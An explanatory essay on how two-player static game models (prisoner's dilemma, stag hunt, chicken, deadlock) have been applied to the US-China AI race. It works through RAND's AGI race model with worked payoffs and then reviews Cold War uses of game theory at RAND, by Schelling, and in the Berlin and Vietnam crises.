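# Limits of two-player static games for analyzing AI governance

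## Two-by-two games and their use for AI politics

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, Zagare and Slantchev's survey of the method's history in international relations, defines a game as any situation in which the choices of two or more actors are interrelated, so that no single actor settles the outcome. These actors, called players, can be people, companies or states, and the stakes can range from trivial to as serious as nuclear war. The smallest model that is still interesting is usually called a two-by-two game, because it has two players with two choices each. Its four possible outcomes fit in a table of four cells.

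People who argue about AI governance (the laws, treaties and company policies that steer AI development) often reason with this model, usually without drawing the table. The players are the United States and China, the choices are to hold back or press on, and the conclusion is that neither can risk holding back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The next day, a reporter asked President Trump about slowing down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two days later the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson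 says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). The White House had already called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", as *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes in arguing against the idea of an AI race.

Companies reason the same way about each other. Anthropic once promised to stop training any model that crossed a certain ability threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy that replaced the promise, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would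 set the pace.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium in one table

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain or accelerate AI development, without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. The payoffs below are only ranks, from 4 for a player's best outcome to 1 for its worst, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China accelerates |
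|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US accelerates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains, the United States gets 3 by restraining and 4 by accelerating. If China accelerates, the United States gets 1 by restraining and 2 by accelerating. Accelerating is better for the United States whatever China does, so it is what game theorists call a dominant choice. The table is symmetrical, so accelerating is dominant for China too. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 2 each, the outcome in the bottom right cell.

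That cell is also the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If the United States switched to restraint while China kept accelerating, the US payoff would fall from 2 to 1, so it has no reason to switch. The same is true for China. The top left cell is not an equilibrium, because either country could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by accelerating while the other held back. Yet both countries prefer the top left cell to the one they end up in. Zagare and Slantchev describe the puzzle this posed for the field, which is that two irrational players can do better than two rational ones.

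Only the order of the payoffs matters to this argument. If each 4 were 400, accelerating would still be dominant, both countries would still accelerate, and neither would get the 400. Kenneth Oye makes this point about all games played only once in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), but it needs qualifying for games where neither choice is dominant. In those games, a player has to guess what the other will do, and the gap between a good outcome and a terrible one affects how confident the guess must be.

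### Four orderings and what each predicts

Changing the order of the payoffs changes the game. Oye writes each of the four outcomes as two letters, C for cooperate and D for defect, with the player's own choice first. In the AI case, CC means that both players restrain themselves, DC that the player accelerates alone, CD that it restrains itself alone, and DD that both accelerate. Four orderings are common in writing about international politics.

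| Game | One player's ranking, best to worst | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | DC, CC, DD, CD | Both accelerate |
| Stag hunt | CC, DC, DD, CD | Both restrain, or both accelerate |
| Chicken | DC, CC, CD, DD | One accelerates, the other restrains |
| Deadlock | DC, DD, CC, CD | Both accelerate |

The US-China table above is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story that the Princeton mathematician A. W. Tucker made up for psychology students. The police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get light sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does. In the AI equivalent, two governments would both welcome a slower and safer pace, but each wants the lead even more and dreads being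 left behind.

In the stag hunt, hunters have surrounded a stag, and all of them eat well if they all hold their places. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal, the stag escapes, and the others go hungry. No hunter wants to leave while the others stay, so the only reason to leave is the suspicion that someone else is about to. The AI version has two governments that think a race is too dangerous to be worth winning, but that would still race if they expected the rival to. Katzke and Futerman (2025) defend roughly this picture for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that a race to build it would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy. The players' preference ordering does not determine which of the two equilibria, mutual restraint or a race, will come about. Oye observes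 that Rousseau told the story to illustrate how people might cooperate, and that the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz later used it to illustrate why states fail to.

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves alone is humiliated, but a collision is worse for both. Two governments are playing chicken over AI if each most wants to be the only one with the most powerful systems, but both regard an all-out race as a catastrophe worse than coming second. The likely outcomes are the two equilibria in which one government presses on and the other gives way, and the payoffs don't determine which one gives way. (In a third equilibrium, both choose at random with particular odds.) Each government therefore has a reason to convince the other that it won't give way, and if neither does, the result is an all-out race.

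Deadlock is the simplest of the four games and perhaps the one that people most often overlook. Both players prefer mutual acceleration to mutual restraint, for instance because both governments expect fast progress to bring enormous benefits and little danger. They would turn down a joint slowdown even if each were sure that the other would comply. According to Oye, a single player with this preference is enough to rule out any deal that benefits both. Countries race in both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, so an onlooker cannot tell from the racing alone whether they are missing a deal that both would prefer. Oye passes on the advice of another political scientist, Harrison Wagner, to suspect deadlock when seeing conflict before asking why the players failed to act on a shared interest. In the opposite game, harmony, each player would rather restrain alone than accelerate alone, and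 the players need no agreement.

Under these orderings, the claim that China wins if America slows down amounts to a single comparison, that restraining alone is worse than both sides accelerating. This is false in chicken but true in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock, which call for quite different diplomacy. In a stag hunt, each government needs little more than convincing evidence that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence is not enough, because each would cheat even on a partner it knew to be honest, so something has to make cheating less attractive. In deadlock, there is nothing to negotiate until a government's preferences change.

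Johnson's remarks leave unclear whether he would accept a slowdown that China verifiably joined, and whether he would then want the United States to keep its side. He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but Reuters also reported that he expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another", which would be pointless in a deadlock. Trump sounded closer to deadlock. He allowed that there could be guardrails, but told reporters that the people raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen", and someone who believes that has little to gain from a joint slowdown. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered a more complete argument in 2024, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes in order to dispute it. In his scenario, both governments take the safety risk seriously but also see that being months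 behind might mean being behind for good, and breaking out of an agreement is too easy and too tempting. These assumptions are enough to rank every outcome for both sides, and the ranking is that of a prisoner's dilemma, though whether it fits AI is disputed.

### From arms control to AI

The vocabulary is much older than the AI debate. By the mid-1960s, scholars of conflict were using the prisoner's dilemma to explain why states run expensive arms races that leave neither side safer. In the 1980s it became central to a broader debate about how states cooperate under anarchy, the political scientists' term for the lack of a higher authority to enforce states' promises. Two books from 1984 shaped this debate. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* showed that selfish players can come to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly and if the cooperators among them deal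 with one another often enough. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* examined international regimes, the rules and institutions that can make cooperation sturdier when many states are involved.

Oye's essay opened a collection in the journal *World Politics* whose contributors applied the same few games to the origins of the First World War, the currency conflicts of the 1930s, trade wars and arms races. He acknowledged that the games were "austere abstractions", but he thought that reducing a tariff dispute and a missile dispute to the same few elements lets a reader see what they have in common and where they really differ.

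AI fits that template easily because two great powers face a danger they may share and a prize each would like for itself, with no court above them. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the policy research organisation RAND, built a US-China model of this kind and titled it *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman write of a "trust dilemma", which is another name for the stag hunt. Less of the other 1980s work has been carried over to AI. Remarks like Trump's and Johnson's use only the game played once, which was Oye's starting point. He went on to ask what happens when rivals meet again, when more of them join in, and when governments try to change the payoffs.

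### The assumptions in the table

Anyone who puts AI politics into such a table makes several assumptions at once, and the later sections test them in turn.

Two-by-two games have only two players, although many states and several companies are involved in AI, and Oye argues that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. The games also treat each player as a unitary actor, meaning one decision-maker with one consistent ranking of outcomes. This assumption fits prisoners and drivers better than governments, which have factions and departments. In Oye's account, arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist the cancellation of a weapon even when it responds to a rival's move. Companies that have spent heavily on data centres might well resist a negotiated slowdown in the same way.

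Two-by-two games also assume that the choices are clear. A suspect either informs or keeps quiet, and afterwards there is no doubt which. But the United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of what would breach the principles they had agreed for détente. AI policies are similarly hard to classify. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states must not build AI first, but then argues for slowing down enough to get through the coming period safely. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. A modeller would have to classify this whole position as either "restrain" or "accelerate", and could make a case for either.

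The payoffs in a two-by-two game are also fixed, whereas real governments can change them, sometimes on purpose. A power that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones reduces both what it could gain from a surprise attack and its rival's fear of one. Oye takes this example from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt once the gains from mutual cooperation rise relative to the gains from exploiting the other side.

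The game is static, meaning that each player moves once without first seeing the other's choice. Zagare and Slantchev think static games are poorly suited to international crises, where the outcome depends on how each side responds to the other's moves. Repeating the game can also overturn its predictions. A player who will face the same rival again has to weigh today's gain from cheating against the cooperation it may lose later, which encourages cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In chicken, repetition may discourage cooperation, because a driver can refuse to swerve now in order to scare the other driver in later rounds. Predictions about AI competition therefore depend heavily on whether it has later rounds. Oye thought most international politics did, but he made an exception for surprise attacks in periods when attackers have the advantage, since one such attack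 changes every later payoff. Aschenbrenner worries that a lag of a few months in AI could become permanent, which would make AI competition a similar exception.

The analyst also assumes that the players act on their payoffs, which experimenters can test with real people, and that both players know the whole table, including each other's payoffs, a condition called complete information. Suppose that the United States would keep to a joint slowdown, because it ranks mutual restraint above leading alone, but China is convinced that the United States would cheat. An analyst who knows the true American ranking models the situation as a stag hunt and sees a good chance of agreement. Chinese officials accelerate because they attribute different payoffs to the United States.

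## Writing down the game: RAND's model of a US-China race

Ranked payoffs are enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, but they can't show how sure a government in a stag hunt must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. In most arguments about AI, people also assert the ranking without deriving it. Abraham and colleagues instead built their payoffs from the value of winning, the value of coming second, the danger of hurrying, and the odds that a slower country wins anyway. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

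### The ingredients

Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy (restrain) and an accelerated one. A country accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risks. Both countries keep working towards AGI even if they restrain, and the model assumes that exactly one of them will develop it, so a moratorium is not among the choices.

The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff A, which is everything it expects to gain from building and using AGI, discounted for delay and uncertainty. The other country receives B, its gain from adopting its rival's AGI. Both payoffs are positive, and a race makes sense only if A is larger than B. If both countries accelerate or both restrain themselves, each has a 50% chance of building AGI first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 1 − x and the other's falls to x, where x is between 0 and 0.5.

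Finally, if either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which stands for dangers such as new biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and conflict between great powers. The model subtracts c with certainty, so c is easiest to read as an expected loss, meaning the added chance of a disaster multiplied by its severity.

The game is symmetrical, so one country's expected payoffs describe both.

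| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Abraham and colleagues give these letters no values. For illustration, let A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. A country that accelerates alone then has a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 40, which averages 82. A country that restrains alone has a 30% chance of 100 and a 70% chance of 40, which averages 58. If both make the same choice, each averages 70. Subtracting c in every outcome where at least one country accelerates gives the following payoffs.

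| Outcome for one country | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
| It restrains alone | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |

When c is 5, accelerating alone is the country's best outcome and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 20, mutual restraint becomes the best outcome and the game is a stag hunt. The value and odds of winning are the same in both cases.

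### Where the game changes

We find the point where one game becomes the other by comparing a country's two options, first against a rival that restrains and then against one that accelerates.

Suppose the rival restrains. By accelerating, the country raises its chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Arriving first instead of second is worth A − B. The expected gain from accelerating, before counting the danger, is therefore

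g = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

which in the example is 0.2 × 60 = 12. But the country also brings on a cost that neither side would otherwise have paid, so its net gain is g − c. That is a gain of 7 when c is 5 and a loss of 8 when c is 20.

If the rival accelerates, both countries incur c whatever this country does. By accelerating too, this country raises its chance of arriving first from x back to 0.5, which is again worth g, and adds no further danger. Its net gain is 12 whether c is 5 or 20.

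Since g is positive, accelerating is always the best reply to an accelerating rival, and mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium. Whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium too depends on c. If g exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the only equilibrium is a race. If c exceeds g, it is a stag hunt, or what RAND calls a coordination game, with both equilibria. (RAND's appendix reaches the same threshold, though its text mixes up which inequalities make acceleration dominant and which one makes the result a dilemma.)

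In the example, the cost only has to exceed 12, because A − B is 60 and accelerating raises the chance of winning by only 20 percentage points. Since x is above zero, g is always less than half of A − B. This threshold is easy to misstate. Abraham and colleagues write in their introduction that cooperation becomes more stable if the perceived costs of AGI are higher than the first-mover advantage, and Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, summarises their result in much the same way. Most readers would take the first-mover advantage to be A − B and wrongly conclude that a cost of 20 is far too low.

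The study's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but the algebra doesn't show that the United States and China are on that side of the threshold. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the RAND newsletter that announced the study, claimed only that a prisoner's dilemma "could also play out" between them. The study's preface goes further, suggesting that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the countries design ways to coordinate, starting from a common understanding of the risks. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about the sizes of g and c, or about how little the two governments trust each other, and the model does not provide either.

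### How sure a country must be of its rival

Let q be the probability a country gives to its rival restraining. With probability q, accelerating brings a net gain of g − c, and with probability 1 − q it brings g. The average is

q(g − c) + (1 − q)g = g − qc.

A country that maximises its expected payoff therefore restrains if q times c exceeds g. Restraint prevents the danger only if the rival restrains too, so the country multiplies c by q, the chance of that happening, before comparing it with g, the gain from hurrying. When g is 12, the rule gives these minimum levels of confidence that the rival will restrain.

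| c | Game | Restrain if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No possible value (12/5 = 2.4) |
| 13 | Stag hunt | 0.92 |
| 20 | Stag hunt | 0.60 |
| 24 | Stag hunt | 0.50 |
| 60 | Stag hunt | 0.20 |

When c is 20, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and both countries prefer it to a race by 20 points. But a government that thinks its rival is equally likely to restrain or accelerate expects a payoff of 54 from restraining and 56 from accelerating, so it accelerates. If its rival reasons the same way, the two end up in a race. So if c exceeds g, a deal would hold once each side believed the other would keep it, but this doesn't show that either side should act on that belief.

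Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. In terms of the rule, verification raises q. At a cost of 20, raising a government's confidence from 0.5 to 0.7 would change its choice, but at a cost of 5, no level of confidence is enough.

At the other extreme, if q is zero, no value of c is large enough. Tan's model describes this case, in which rivals are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate, so the shared harm of a catastrophe "cancels out" of the decision. Tan distinguishes this from the RAND model, in which countries choose before a race begins. The two results are compatible, and which one applies today depends on whether a government still sees a real chance that its rival will hold back.

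### How neutral the model is

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral". They hope policymakers can use it to distinguish risks from the technology itself from risks created by incentives, which cooperation might reduce. The model is neutral in the useful sense that an official who fears China more than AI and one who fears AI more than China can both enter their own values and see exactly where they disagree.

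The model rules out two of the four games in the previous section. Deadlock can't occur because mutual restraint always beats mutual acceleration by exactly c, and chicken can't occur because accelerating is always the best reply to acceleration. No positive value of c can represent the view that a joint slowdown would leave both countries worse off. A negative c would mean that hurried development benefits everyone, which is roughly what some people in Washington and Silicon Valley believe. The appendix considers this case but dismisses it as implausible.

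The study lists eleven limitations of its own, mostly about the payoffs. Coming second might be better than coming first, for instance if a country can copy the leader cheaply. In that case B exceeds A, g is negative, and restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. One country might gain more from winning than the other, or be better able to push the risks onto others. The size of the prize might depend on how great the danger is. Hurrying might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down. Speed might also have little to do with risk, or the danger might be greater if both countries accelerate than if only one does. The model also combines the gains from inventing AGI with those from spreading it through the economy, although the United States may care more about inventing it and China about spreading it.

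The other limitations concern timing, information and the number of players. Governments might move one after the other rather than at the same time. The chance of developing AGI might change as knowledge accumulates, or AGI might never arrive. Each country might have private information, and the two might read the same information differently. There are also more than two actors, including private firms. The study includes a repeated version of the game, which lets the players choose more than once but keeps most of the other assumptions.

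A few changes to the example show how much hangs on these choices.

The payoff table assigns no catastrophic risk to mutual restraint, although the study describes baseline AGI as lower-risk, not risk-free. Suppose that even carefully built AGI brings an expected loss of 10 to each country, while the total loss if anyone accelerates stays at 20. Mutual restraint is then worth 60 instead of 70, which is less than the 62 from accelerating alone, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Only the extra danger from accelerating offsets g, and a person can think AGI extremely dangerous without thinking that a slower route would be much safer.

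The model also leaves out any loss from delayed benefits, since A and B stay the same however long AGI takes. If delay under mutual restraint reduced each country's payoff by 8, and c were 5, mutual restraint would be worth 62 and mutual acceleration 65, which would make the game a deadlock.

The model also assigns the same cost whether one country accelerates or both do. If the cost were 5 when one accelerates and 20 when both do, accelerating alone would be worth 77, mutual restraint 70, restraining alone 53 and mutual acceleration 50. These payoffs make the game chicken. The appendix treats chicken as requiring unrealistic conditions, such as a restraining country being more likely to win, but here it requires only that a two-sided race be more dangerous than a one-sided one, which the study lists as a possibility.

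In RAND's table, both countries suffer c even when the restraining country builds its safer AGI first. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by contrast, catastrophe comes only through the winner's AI. Under that rule, a country in the example that restrains against an accelerating rival has a 30% chance of winning, and if it wins, neither country suffers c. If c were 50, restraining alone would be worth 23 and mutual acceleration 20, so restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to accelerate. In RAND's table, no value of c is large enough to make restraint the better choice against such a rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that high enough risk can make slowing down the only equilibrium, in a model where the risk depends on how far AI capabilities have outrun safety.

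Abraham and colleagues also assume that countries guide their firms, and they leave out the firms' own tactics. But a government that can't slow its companies doesn't really have the option to restrain, and if one American company accelerates against Washington's wishes, both countries incur c anyway. The model doesn't let countries interfere with each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the same rivalry and finds that the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

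### From the inequality to the evidence

The same procedure applies to any model of this kind. An analyst writes the table with every payoff built from stated quantities, finds the inequality that determines which game the table represents, and asks who could measure the terms in that inequality. In the RAND example, the terms are A − B, x and c, and a country deciding what to do also needs a value for q.

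A − B depends on how long a lead in AGI would last. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND study, Sytsma (2026) simulated thousands of races between a leading and a following economy. In about a fifth of the runs, the economies were on course to return to parity. In the rest, the gap tended to widen, but by very different amounts. The leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39% to 62% of all runs, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment could adjust. In the runs that diverged more slowly, the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich. These shares reflect the ranges Sytsma chose for the inputs, some of which he calls "fundamentally speculative", and the model leaves out misuse and loss of control. The study is good evidence that nobody can yet put a number on A − B, and a government's estimate would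 also have to include military and political gains.

The available measurements are of something related to x. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. This is a rough guide to the Chinese lag, since many leading Chinese models are open-weight. But x describes what would happen if one side slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this point about proposals for American companies to slow down without a deal with China. Some of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and would continue. Some comes from American work, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and might slow if American progress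 did. Today's gap in months doesn't separate the two, and the game depends heavily on x. If x were 0.4, g would be 6, and a country facing a cost of 20 would need only 30% confidence in its rival. If x were 0.1, g would be 24 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Expert surveys are the closest thing to a measurement of c. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) extend the RAND approach to a moratorium and put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, that between 38% and 51% of researchers in large surveys saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale, and that earlier surveys found a 31% risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. Their 15% is a judgement in the middle of this range, and they acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. A modeller must also decide how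 bad the catastrophe would be compared with winning, and surveys of AI researchers can't determine this. At a 15% risk, c = 20 implies that the catastrophe would be a loss of about 133, a third more than the value of winning. With the same catastrophe and a 5% risk, c would be about 7 and the example would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

No benchmark or survey of researchers covers the remaining variable, q. Intelligence agencies can look for signs that a rival is holding back, and inspectors could do so under an agreement. But each government's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do, so an American estimate of q is partly an estimate of how likely Beijing thinks Washington is to hold back.

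## What game theory did for Cold War nuclear strategy

Nuclear strategists in the 1950s had the same trouble finding numbers. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so every payoff and probability in a model of such a war was a guess. RAND, which then got most of its money from the US Air Force, did much of the modelling. Both defenders and critics of game models of AI politics cite what followed. Defenders credit the strategists with ideas that helped to prevent a nuclear war, while critics blame them for reckless advice over Berlin and for the bombing of North Vietnam.

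### Two war games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians built a simulation of world politics called the Cold War Game, which they hoped to develop into a tool for testing real strategies. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) uses RAND's archives to reconstruct it and a rival version that RAND's social scientists made in response. In the mathematicians' version, players jointly ran nineteen countries, traded five commodities, negotiated alliances, organised strikes and coups, and could fight with conventional or atomic weapons. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted experts to use their judgement only in setting up the model. During play, a participant was to act as "something like an analogue computer", turning circumstances into decisions.

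The rules gave the results of a hydrogen bomb attack as fixed percentages. Under one rule, an attacker that had not yet been hit that year usually destroyed half of the target's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its forces. If the attacker had already been hit, the figures fell to 30%, 15% and 15%. If a country was attacked several times in a year, only the worst attack counted. A player could therefore do more damage by striking first, and a country that had been bombed once could lose little more that year.

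The players used nuclear weapons readily. In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by attacking each other with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, an imaginary Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. The final game covered about two years of imagined time and ended when atomic war broke out.

RAND's social scientists thought the whole design was ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues wrote their own game, which they and others played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Teams played the American, Soviet and Western European governments. They submitted written moves to referees, who could reject any move the real government could not have made and decided how much the other teams would learn about each move. A "Committee on Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines, inventions and the deaths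 of important people. The fourth round occupied its players, including three senior State Department diplomats, almost full-time for a month.

The players did not use nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison, a RAND colleague, wrote that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. The Soviet team avoided dramatic aggression, and this restraint divided the Western allies. The European players balked at heavy military spending, and France's unstable governments exasperated the American team.

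Emery concludes that realism held these players back by making them feel the weight of their decisions. That may well be true, but the comparison can't establish it because the games also differed in other ways. The mathematicians' players could see each other's boards, while the social scientists' teams moved in secret. Most of those teams were also told to do what their government would probably do. No government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so the instructions themselves favoured restraint.

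The choice of players probably mattered too. Weintraub (2016), in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, quotes the game theorist Martin Shubik recalling a half-joking recipe from bigger war games for making a game go nuclear: have fewer generals and diplomats and give more power to people in their early twenties. Emery also allows that the mathematicians' players may not have taken their game seriously, or may have wanted to see what they could do in it.

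The mathematicians' project failed because they never managed to turn human behaviour into reliable numbers for payoff tables. Robert Specht, a RAND mathematician, had foreseen that a realistic game would soon become too complicated to repeat, while a repeatable one would leave out too much. When critics complained that the game was unrealistic, Helmer replied that he had not aimed for realism in the details. That would be a fair defence of a teaching exercise, but it is a weak one for a game meant to test strategies. The social scientists thought the mathematicians had only hidden their judgement in the choice of numbers. For example, the damage rules fixed how many people a country would lose, but a payoff has to express how much its leaders would give up to avoid losing them.

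Neither exercise tested a two-by-two game. The mathematicians' version had at least three players and many possible moves, so the wars that occurred in it are not evidence about what any payoff table predicts.

### Schelling and the Berlin memo

Thomas Schelling, the strategist people most often associate with game theory, was an economist who had worked on negotiations over American foreign aid before spending a year at RAND in 1958–59. He shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics for using game theory to explain conflict and cooperation, although he used very little mathematics. *Some Like it Cold* (Sent, 2006) describes how he came to see war as a violent form of bargaining, in which each superpower wanted to dominate the other but both wanted to avoid a nuclear exchange.

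Schelling gave strategists much of their vocabulary. He distinguished deterrence, persuading a rival not to do something, from compellence, his term for persuading it to act. He showed that a player can gain by giving up options. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver gains an advantage if the other driver can see that he can no longer steer. Schelling argued that when a game has several equilibria, players tend to settle on one that stands out, which he called a focal point. He also thought that a threat too terrible to carry out on purpose might still work if it created a real chance of events getting out of control.

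Schelling also argued that deterrence is stable when each side's weapons could survive an attack and hit back, because neither side then gains by striking first. This advice is meant to reduce the risk of a war that nobody wants, but a government that follows his advice on threats deliberately raises that risk. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on his legacy, points out that he developed both ideas at almost the same time.

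The second line of thinking reached President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. West Berlin was deep inside East Germany, where the United States and its allies could not defend it with conventional forces. In a memo Kennedy read that July, Schelling argued that Moscow would not believe a threat of all-out nuclear attack, and that using nuclear weapons to win a local battle would serve little purpose. If the United States used them at all, it should be in "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". The number of targets destroyed would matter less than what Soviet leaders concluded about American resolve and the danger of going on. *Memorandum for the President* (1961), dated 21 July, called Schelling's paper "very intelligent". It suggested that, if Kennedy found the argument persuasive, the Defense Department should start work on the "hideous jump between conventional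 warfare and a single massive all-out blast".

Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, asked what the other side was supposed to do after a demonstration strike. If the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided it was sensible to launch everything first. He called it "a mug's game". This was game-theoretic reasoning too, since Nitze worked out the best reply at each step. He showed that the argument for a demonstration strike included no good reason for the exchange to stop, though he did not prove that such a strike would fail.

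Schelling also ran role-play exercises on Berlin for senior officials that year. According to Sent, he wrote provocative scenarios but could not get the players to start a war.

By October, Nitze's own office had drawn up a sequence of steps for a Berlin crisis that included "demonstration" shots. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the sequence ran from political measures to general nuclear war. Kennedy sent a sequence of this kind to General Lauris Norstad, NATO's military commander in Europe. Norstad replied in November that "we should plan for these things, but we cannot plan on them," according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XIV, Berlin Crisis, 1961-1962*. He also expected the West Germans to reject the plan because they feared losing Hamburg to a quick Soviet advance.

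The plan resembles Schelling's memo, and Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the memo had made a deep impression on the president. But the resemblance doesn't prove that the plan came from the memo. Officials could not hold Berlin with conventional forces or credibly threaten to destroy the world over it, so they had their own reasons to look for something in between. Schelling also made his argument in words, without a payoff table.

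### Graduated pressure in Vietnam

In 1965 the Johnson administration began bombing North Vietnam in gradually increasing steps, partly to persuade its government to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. John McNaughton, who had to plan a campaign that would send North Vietnam the right signal, asked Schelling for advice. The two had become friends while administering American aid in Europe, and Schelling had turned down a job at the Pentagon, recommended McNaughton for it and promised to advise him. Schelling thought that the bombing should last no more than a few weeks. Beyond that, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted by Sent, he was "stumped" and "had no idea where to begin". The campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, lasted more than three and a half years, and North Vietnam did not give in.

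The personal connection is well documented, but the connection to game theory is much weaker. Whether bombing would work depended on how much punishment North Vietnam's leaders would accept before abandoning the war in the South. In a game, that limit is part of their payoffs, which an analyst has to know before starting and could not have derived from a theorem.

Ellsberg (1970), in the draft paper *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, suggests that some officials may have been copying the pressure that seemed to have worked against the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Daniel Ellsberg was a former student of Schelling's and was working at the Pentagon when the escalation began. He adds that the crises over Berlin and Cuba had partly inspired the literature on crisis management by Schelling and by Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist. An official could therefore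 have learned graduated pressure from Cuba without reading either of them. Rolling Thunder also had ordinary military aims, such as destroying industry and cutting supply routes, which makes it a poor test of a theory about signals. It is better evidence about using such a theory as the planners did, without a good estimate of what would make the other side yield.

### How much influence game theory had

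In 1991, Albert Wohlstetter, one of RAND's best-known strategists, dismissed the popular story that RAND's game theorists taught America's leaders how to think about nuclear war. Kaplan told a version of that story in his book *The Wizards of Armageddon*, and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* made this type of theorist famous. Wohlstetter said that early writers had romanticised scientists as using game theory to reach authoritative decisions, which he called "a vast exaggeration", and that later writers had portrayed the same people as heartless gamblers.

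Wohlstetter was defending himself and his friends, but independent evidence supports part of his case. Weintraub, reviewing recent histories, reports that systems analysis, which compares whole weapons programmes by their costs and effects, dominated RAND's interests by the 1960s. Zagare (2018) notes in *Explaining the Long Peace* that applications of game theory to national security almost disappeared from the international relations literature for nearly two decades after Schelling's most influential book appeared in 1960.

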